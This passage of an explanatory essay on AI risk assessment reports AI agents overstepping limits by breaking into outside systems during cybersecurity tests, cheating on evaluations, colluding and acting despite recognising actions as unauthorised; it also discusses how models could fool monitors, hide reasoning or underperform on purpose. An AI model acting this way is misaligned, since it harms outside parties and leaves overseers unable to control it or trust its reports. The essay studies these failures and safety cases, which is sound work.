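Blaming all four incidents on the open internet connection would miss these differences. Opus 4.7 needed to check whether it had authorisation, and the early Opus 4.6 needed a working way to stop. The internal model eventually recognised a real company and left it alone, but this was probably luck, because when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

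In the Mythos 5 incident, a more reliable reading of the evidence would probably not have been enough to prevent the harm, since the model continued even when it acknowledged the risk. A model that respected the obvious limits of an exercise would have prevented it. Proper isolation would have too, and Anthropic believes it would have prevented all of the incidents. However, closing the connection would have protected the outside companies without making the model any less reckless, and people might never have discovered the recklessness.

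Alignment and control also affected each other. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, which reads the agent's reasoning as well as its actions, over the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because it too accepted the model's claims about a simulation. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. The approver in Claude Code's auto mode, which doesn't see the agent's explanations, would have refused 66% of the actions, but only 7% of the internal model's, perhaps because those looked like ordinary work for such a test. A company therefore can't assume its monitor will work equally well against every kind of misbehaviour.

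Anthropic found no single cause in Mythos 5's training, but it now regrets one decision. It had trained two versions, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It released the other version, which staff found more usable and which scored only slightly worse on the alignment tests of the time. In a later experiment, a version with more of these exercises averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning, against 4.1 for Mythos 5, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst).

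Newer models do better. In 150 simulated runs of a similar exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was fake, so the percentages may overstate how often the models would do this on a real network. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently.

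### The Hugging Face break-in, July 2026

OpenAI's agents also broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, but this time many agents worked together. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that they communicated without permission, gained internet access that the tests were meant to block, and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to their test problems.

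OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it states that they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". Some press commentary has concluded that OpenAI underestimated its agents. This is a fair inference about the isolation, because the agents got through isolation that OpenAI had tested, by exploiting previously unknown flaws, but OpenAI doesn't give underestimation as the reason the monitors were missing. It explains that it ran these tests with fewer safeguards than its products have, to find out what the models could do. Elicitation can therefore create a problem, because testers push an agent to its limits after removing some of the protection.

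Underestimating the agents' capability also doesn't fully explain what happened, because at least some people at OpenAI had evidence of what the agents could do, and no one stopped the tests in time. An internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission in late May, but the staff who led the response to a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant this was. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

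Greater skill might have removed part of the agents' motive. Of the 898 problems in the test, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the problems the agents discussed among themselves. But some of the 198 may have no solution, and the only good outcome on those was for the agent to stop. Most of the agents had already obtained the expected answer by cheating, and carried on because they wrongly believed the scoring required more. An agent that understood the scoring better might have left Hugging Face alone but still cheated.

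The break-in would not have happened if the agents had kept to their task. Some refused to take part after reading what the others were doing, but one recognised an action as unauthorised and still went ahead when another agent told it to. OpenAI found that a training run used to produce the main model had reinforced increasingly complex forms of cheating, so the tendency to cheat had probably been growing before the test began.

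Tighter safeguards would very likely have prevented it too. When OpenAI replayed the July activity, its new monitors raised an alert well before the breach. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, objects that recognising misbehaviour in one agent's record is different from raising a usable alert when there are millions of records. The September case, in which OpenAI's monitors flagged a model within 15 minutes, partly addresses this objection.

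Independent evidence covers only part of what happened. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page analysis therefore provides a good deal of evidence about how the agents behaved that week. Outsiders have to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of the warnings in May and June and of why nobody acted on them.

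## Combining the three into a decision to deploy

Before the company puts a new version of its office assistant to work, it has to turn what it knows about capability, alignment and control into one decision. It can start by estimating how often something will go wrong:

harmful events = tasks × chance of a harmful attempt × chance the agent can complete it × chance the safeguards miss it

Suppose the current assistant carries out 10,000 tasks a month, counting every message it sorts and every file it saves. It attempts something harmful in 0.1% of them and is capable of completing 80% of those attempts. The safeguards miss 10% of the harmful actions it could complete. A better-behaved successor then does so well in its first weeks that staff relax the approvals until 40% of harmful actions get through.

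| | Present assistant | Successor, old approvals | Successor, relaxed approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks a month | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance of a harmful attempt | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Chance the agent can complete it | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Chance the safeguards miss it | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| Harmful events a month | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2 |

The successor attempts harm half as often, but under the relaxed approvals it causes two and a half times as many harmful events. To keep harmful events to 0.8 a month or fewer, the company can relax the approvals only until 16% of harmful actions get through, because 0.8 / (10,000 × 0.0005 × 1) = 0.16.

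A similar case arose with a real model in April 2026. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) called Claude Mythos Preview the best-aligned model the company had released, yet rated its overall risk higher than that of earlier models. Mythos Preview was much more capable, including at getting round restrictions, and people let it work with less supervision. Anthropic's reasoning was much like the formula. A model causes harm only if it attempts a harmful action and the attempt succeeds, so the company assessed these two conditions separately.

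### Where the product misleads

The multiplication is correct only if each number describes the cases that remain after the previous step. The 10%, for example, has to be the share of harmful actions that safeguards miss, counting only those this agent attempts and can complete. But a company is more likely to measure each number separately, on whatever tasks are convenient.

Suppose the approvals stop every harmful action in 90% of the assistant's tasks but don't cover the shared drive, where the other 10% take place. Averaged over all tasks, the safeguards would miss 10% of harmful actions. The present assistant makes ten harmful attempts a month. If all ten are payments, none does harm, but if all ten are on the drive, eight do. The formula gives 0.8 harmful actions a month in both cases. If an agent behaved worse where nobody was checking, the true figure would be closer to eight.

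An upgrade can also change several of the numbers at once. A more skilful assistant misreads fewer scans, so it proposes fewer harmful payments by mistake. It is also more likely to complete whatever it attempts, and it may write more convincing requests for approval. The company therefore can't predict the effect of an upgrade by changing only the third number.

The chance of a harmful attempt is particularly hard to measure because it is so small. To be 95% confident that it is below 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 test runs with no harmful attempts, and more if the assistant recognised some of the runs as tests.

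An average can also hide uncertainty about the model as a whole. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the model never attempts harm and a 10% chance that it does so in 1% of tasks. The average is again 0.1%, so the formula gives 0.8 events a month, but the company will see either none or about eight. A trial month would almost certainly show which, because a model that causes an average of eight visible events a month has only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of causing none. But a trial in spring would not reveal misbehaviour that occurs only when the model closes the accounts at the end of the year.

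The formula also counts every harmful event as equal. The company would do better to estimate each kind of harm separately and multiply by its cost:

| Harm | Events a month | Cost of each | Expected monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| File saved in the wrong folder | 20 | €10 | €200 |
| Payment to the wrong account | 0.8 | €2,000 | €1,600 |
| Payroll file sent to a stranger | 0.01 | €300,000 | €3,000 |

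The payroll leak would happen about once in eight years, but it accounts for more than half of the expected cost. That share may understate the leak's importance, because a small company can absorb a misdirected payment every month but might not survive the leak.

### Four arguments for safety

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how a developer might argue that an AI system is unlikely enough to cause catastrophic harm. The developer defines the system and its setting, lists the outcomes it must prevent, and argues that their probability over a stated period is below some threshold, such as 0.1%. The paper recommends lower thresholds for more severe harms, as in aviation, where regulators weigh the likelihood of an event against its severity.

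They sort the arguments a developer could use into four kinds, which fit the company's formula fairly well:

| Argument | What the developer claims | What it means for the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The agent couldn't cause the harm in any realistic setting | The chance of completing an attempt is close to zero |
| Control | The agent couldn't cause the harm with these safeguards in place | Almost nothing gets through, even if the agent tries its best |
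| Trustworthiness | The agent could cause the harm but reliably behaves as intended | The chance of an attempt is close to zero |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge the system to be safe | AI advisers, not people, estimate the risk |

To argue that an AI is unable to cause a particular harm, testers first list the strategies that a user or the AI itself could use to cause it if nothing restricted the AI. They then design simpler tasks that anyone following those strategies would have to be able to do, and train the AI to do them. If the AI still fails, the developer has good evidence that it couldn't cause the harm. The argument's weak point is that the list may leave out a strategy that users later find.

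A control argument has the same structure, except that the testers try to cause the harm with the safeguards on. It assumes that some users and some copies of the model are trying as hard as they can to get past those safeguards, so it also depends on how capable the model is.

Trustworthiness arguments rely on tests of behaviour in many situations, and Clymer and colleagues describe two ways these tests can mislead. Real use may differ from the tests, for example if thousands of users try harder than the testers did to make the model misbehave. The tests may also miss rare inputs that cause a catastrophic mistake. If one task in 100,000 contains such an input, 1,000 tests have a 99% chance of missing it, but an office assistant that handles 10,000 tasks a month has about a 70% chance of meeting it within a year. Developers could address these problems by showing that a model isn't just waiting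 for a good opportunity to misbehave, or by reading from its internal workings whether it represents an action as harmful. Clymer and colleagues expect both to require fundamental research.

Deference needs a trustworthiness argument first, because the developer has to show that its AI advisers are honest as well as competent. The company would be relying on deference if it connected the assistant to the bank because another AI had declared it safe. A second model that blocks individual payments is a safeguard, so it belongs in a control argument.

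Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely first on inability, then on control, then on trustworthiness and finally on deference as AI systems become more powerful. They also rate sixteen example arguments on how soon developers could use them, how much confidence they could give, and whether they would still work for very powerful systems, and no argument gets the top rating on all three.

### When capability evidence stops being enough

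In 2024 the British government's AI Safety Institute (AISI) considered capability tests sufficient for assessing the most serious risks from existing models. The models lacked the skills to cause harms such as an irreversible loss of human control, so there was no need to show that they behaved well or had adequate safeguards. AISI added that much more capable models might require other kinds of argument and evidence.

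The formula shows why this was reasonable. Even with no safeguards, the assistant's ten harmful attempts a month would cause only about one harmful event in eight years if it could complete one in a thousand of them. If it could complete 80%, they would cause eight a month.

The argument from limited capability has weakened across Anthropic's own reports. Anthropic's pilot report on Claude Opus 4 (2025) concluded that the risk was low partly because the model was unreliable on complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of independent work. METR reviewed the report and agreed, partly because of the model's limited capabilities. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) described Claude Opus 4.6 as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that take a specialist hours. Two months later, Anthropic gave the length of such tasks as "hours or days"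 when describing Mythos Preview.

Developers also find it harder to show that a model lacks a capability once the best models pass the available tests. Anthropic had this problem in August when it assessed whether its models could automate AI research. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes its admission that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Anthropic's February report had rated the risk from automated research as very low, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

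### An objection from safety engineering

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and AI researchers often cite such industries to explain why they want safety cases too. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) accept that safety cases could be useful for AI but object that researchers have borrowed the name and left out much of the method. If nothing carries over from the older industries, their success with safety cases is no reason to expect the same for AI.

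Above all, they find too little attention to the whole life of a system in the AI work they reviewed. In established practice, engineers begin the safety case with the design and keep revising it until they retire the system. Most of the AI work concentrates on release, when the developer argues that the model is safe because tests have found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout its development, and tests, such as those for bird strikes, are only one part of the case.

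Feakins and colleagues warn that a safety case written at the end can become "paper safety", a document that approves a decision already made. They also criticise an AI safety case that presents evidence for a claim without an argument connecting the two. The office company would make the same mistake if it concluded that the assistant was safe because it had passed tests on 100 invoices, without explaining why those invoices resemble the ones that will arrive next year.

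The criticism is only partly fair to Clymer and colleagues, who recommend that auditors keep monitoring a system after release and withdraw approval if new evidence undermines the case. It is stronger when applied to development, because a safety case that began with the final test scores would probably have left out Anthropic's choice between two versions of Mythos 5, a choice the company now regrets. The comparison with engines has limits, though, because engineers can predict how a design change will affect an engine much better than AI developers can predict how a training change will affect a model. AI developers will probably have to rely more heavily on testing for some time.

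Researchers also disagree about whether outside experts should write a "risk case" alongside each safety case. Clymer and colleagues recommend it so that evaluators hear both sides. Feakins and colleagues reply that safety authorities, including Britain's Ministry of Defence, have considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. Whether or not the criticism is called a risk case, a developer's argument benefits from a critic who has seen the evidence, as METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports show.

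### An alignment claim that depends on a lack of skill

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) considers whether the model might misuse its access inside an organisation, for instance by distorting safety research or hiding weaknesses in code. According to METR (2026), Anthropic relied on four general claims. Anthropic expected its training methods to produce models without dangerous, consistent goals, and its alignment assessment had found none in Opus 4.6. It also claimed that the model could not undermine that assessment and had limited ability to reason in hidden ways or carry out long tasks.

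Two of these claims are about alignment and two are about capability. The alignment assessment depends on the capability claims, because a good result means little if the model could have hidden what the testers were looking for. Suppose there was a 5% chance, before any tests, that a model had a dangerous goal. Suppose also that a harmless model always passes the assessment, while a dangerous one passes 2% of the time if it can't hide its goal and 90% of the time if it can. The table shows what a pass would then tell the developer:

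| Could a dangerous model hide its goal? | Chance that it would pass | Chance that a model which passed is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| No | 2% | 0.1% |
| Probably not (10% chance that it could) | 10.8% | 0.6% |
| Yes | 90% | 4.5% |

A pass lowers the risk from 5% to about 0.1% if the model can't hide its goal, but barely lowers it if the model can. Even a 10% chance that the model can hide its goal raises the risk after a pass to more than five times that 0.1%.

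In its March 2026 review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It disagreed mainly about how reliably the alignment assessment would reveal misalignment. METR thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. It recommended deeper study of evaluation awareness and of misaligned reasoning that a model disguises.

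METR added that its confidence rested partly on Opus 4.6 having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Public use provides sensible evidence about harms that are frequent and easy to see, but a developer doesn't have that evidence when deciding whether to release a model. Anthropic gets a little of it before release by letting its own staff use new models. A lack of known incidents can also mislead. Months later, Anthropic disclosed that an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to a real system during a test.

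### Anthropic's report of August 2026

Anthropic set out its argument more formally in a 186-page Risk Report published in August, which covers Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a somewhat more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally. thezvi goes through the report's claims one by one in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misalignment that its safeguards fail to prevent. It considers eight routes to such harm, including a model holding back effort on safety research, corrupting the training of future models, and copying itself out of Anthropic's systems.

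The report divides the misalignment that could lead to harm by these routes into three kinds. Known misalignment is the kind Anthropic has reason to believe exists. Unknown, severe misalignment can be pervasive, which means that it would appear across a wide range of situations, or context-dependent, which means that it would appear only under narrow conditions that tests might not include. Anthropic breaks down the risk from each kind in the same way:

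risk = probability of occurrence × expected harm if it occurs × fraction of the harm left unmitigated

The total is the sum of the three. Unlike the office company's formula, this one includes the size of the harm. The report's judgements are in words:

| Kind of misalignment | Probability of occurrence | Expected harm if it occurs | Fraction left unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Already observed | Low | Low, since mitigation is likely |
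| Unknown, severe, pervasive | Very low | Not claimed to be low | Uncertain, since mitigation is only "somewhat likely" |
| Unknown, severe, context-dependent | Judged together with harm | Low overall, with less confidence | Low, since mitigation is likely |

The case that pervasive misalignment poses little risk therefore depends mainly on its being very unlikely. Anthropic doesn't claim that the harm would be small if it did occur, and is only moderately confident of preventing that harm. thezvi doubts that even moderate confidence is justified, because misalignment of this kind would already have escaped detection. That is a strong objection to relying on monitors, though isolation and limited permissions could still help even if nobody recognised the problem.

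thezvi also observes that the formula is true by definition and that nobody knows how to measure its parts. It is still useful for showing which claims support the conclusion. The most important is Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, the skills a model would need to undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. The evidence is that the models did poorly when testers asked them to reason without showing it, keep things out of their written reasoning, disguise their actions, or choose the right moment to act.

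Claim 1 is about capability, but it also supports Anthropic's conclusions about alignment and control. Anthropic considers pervasive misalignment very unlikely partly because it has seen no sign of it, which is good evidence only if the models couldn't hide the signs. It also expects its monitors to catch harmful behaviour, which again assumes that the models can't conceal it. Anthropic acknowledges in the report that many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. The errors would also multiply, so if pervasive misalignment were five times as likely as Anthropic believed, and twice as much of the harm got past the safeguards, that part of the risk would be ten times as high.

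Claim 1 in turn depends on an assumption about alignment, because a model that does badly on tests of hiding its reasoning may lack the skill or may have underperformed on purpose. Research on models' internal activity offers some independent reassurance, and a model would need considerable skill to fake weakness consistently across many tests. But as models become more capable, a poor score becomes weaker evidence that they lack the skill.

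### Monitoring gaps and the move to "low"

Anthropic's case for control relies largely on the argument that a misaligned model would have to try repeatedly, so the company would probably catch it at least once. This can work even with patchy monitoring. If the monitors have a 5% chance of catching each attempt, and the attempts are independent, they have about a 92% chance of catching at least one of fifty, but only a 5% chance of stopping harm that takes a single attempt. The argument also fails if a model can tell where the monitoring is weak and acts only there, which is one of the skills the models lack according to Claim 1.

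*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security writer's commentary, explains that Anthropic's monitoring doesn't cover all use of agents inside the company and is much more thorough for some kinds of work than others. METR spent three weeks early in 2026 looking for weaknesses in the monitoring and found several, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

In one incident, Anthropic was neither logging nor monitoring an employee's use of AI. An agent working for this employee on a sensitive computing cluster started other agents without the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. People noticed because the jobs were missing. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, but its monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all sensitive work.

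Safeguards against biological misuse had a longer gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop Claude helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the record of what they would have flagged, so the logs did not show the problem. A later search of the saved conversations found no evidence of worrying misuse. But the February report had rated this risk on the assumption that the filters were working, and Anthropic has since revised the rating. This seems close to what Feakins and colleagues call paper safety, because the safeguard existed in the document but was missing from part of the system.

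Anthropic's published ratings of the risk from misalignment changed over the year:

| Report | Main models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

"Low" and "very low" are easy to confuse. The system card for Mythos 5 at first gave both, until Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary to "very low" in June. Neither term is defined numerically, so readers can't tell how much the risk grew between April and August.

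Axios reports that Anthropic attributed the August change to recent cybersecurity incidents. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the main one happened in late July, when the British institute tested models with their normal safeguards removed and deliberately gave them internet access. In ten of 122 runs of one challenge, a model, in most cases Mythos 5, took unauthorised action against real outside targets. Anthropic had not seen the records of those runs when it wrote its report.

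Anthropic still considered its eight claims strong enough for "very low" but chose "low" because it had become less certain. thezvi agrees with the choice and points out that the argument couldn't have justified a better rating anyway, because one of the eight claims is that the risk from deliberately caused misalignment is low, and the total risk can't be lower than the risk from one source. He also doubts that ruling out eight routes to catastrophe is much evidence about routes nobody has listed. The July incident is a good reason for caution here, since it changed the rating without showing that any of the eight claims was false.

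The three ratings don't cover exactly the same harms either. The February rating included honest mistakes in high-stakes situations. The April and August ratings exclude honest mistakes, yet the rating rose even though its scope had narrowed. Anthropic believes that the agent that deleted the jobs meant to delete only its own, but it has no record to confirm this. If Anthropic is right, even a catastrophic accident of this kind would not count towards the August rating. The office company, which worries mostly about misread scans and deleted contracts, would have to estimate those risks from its own tests and logs.
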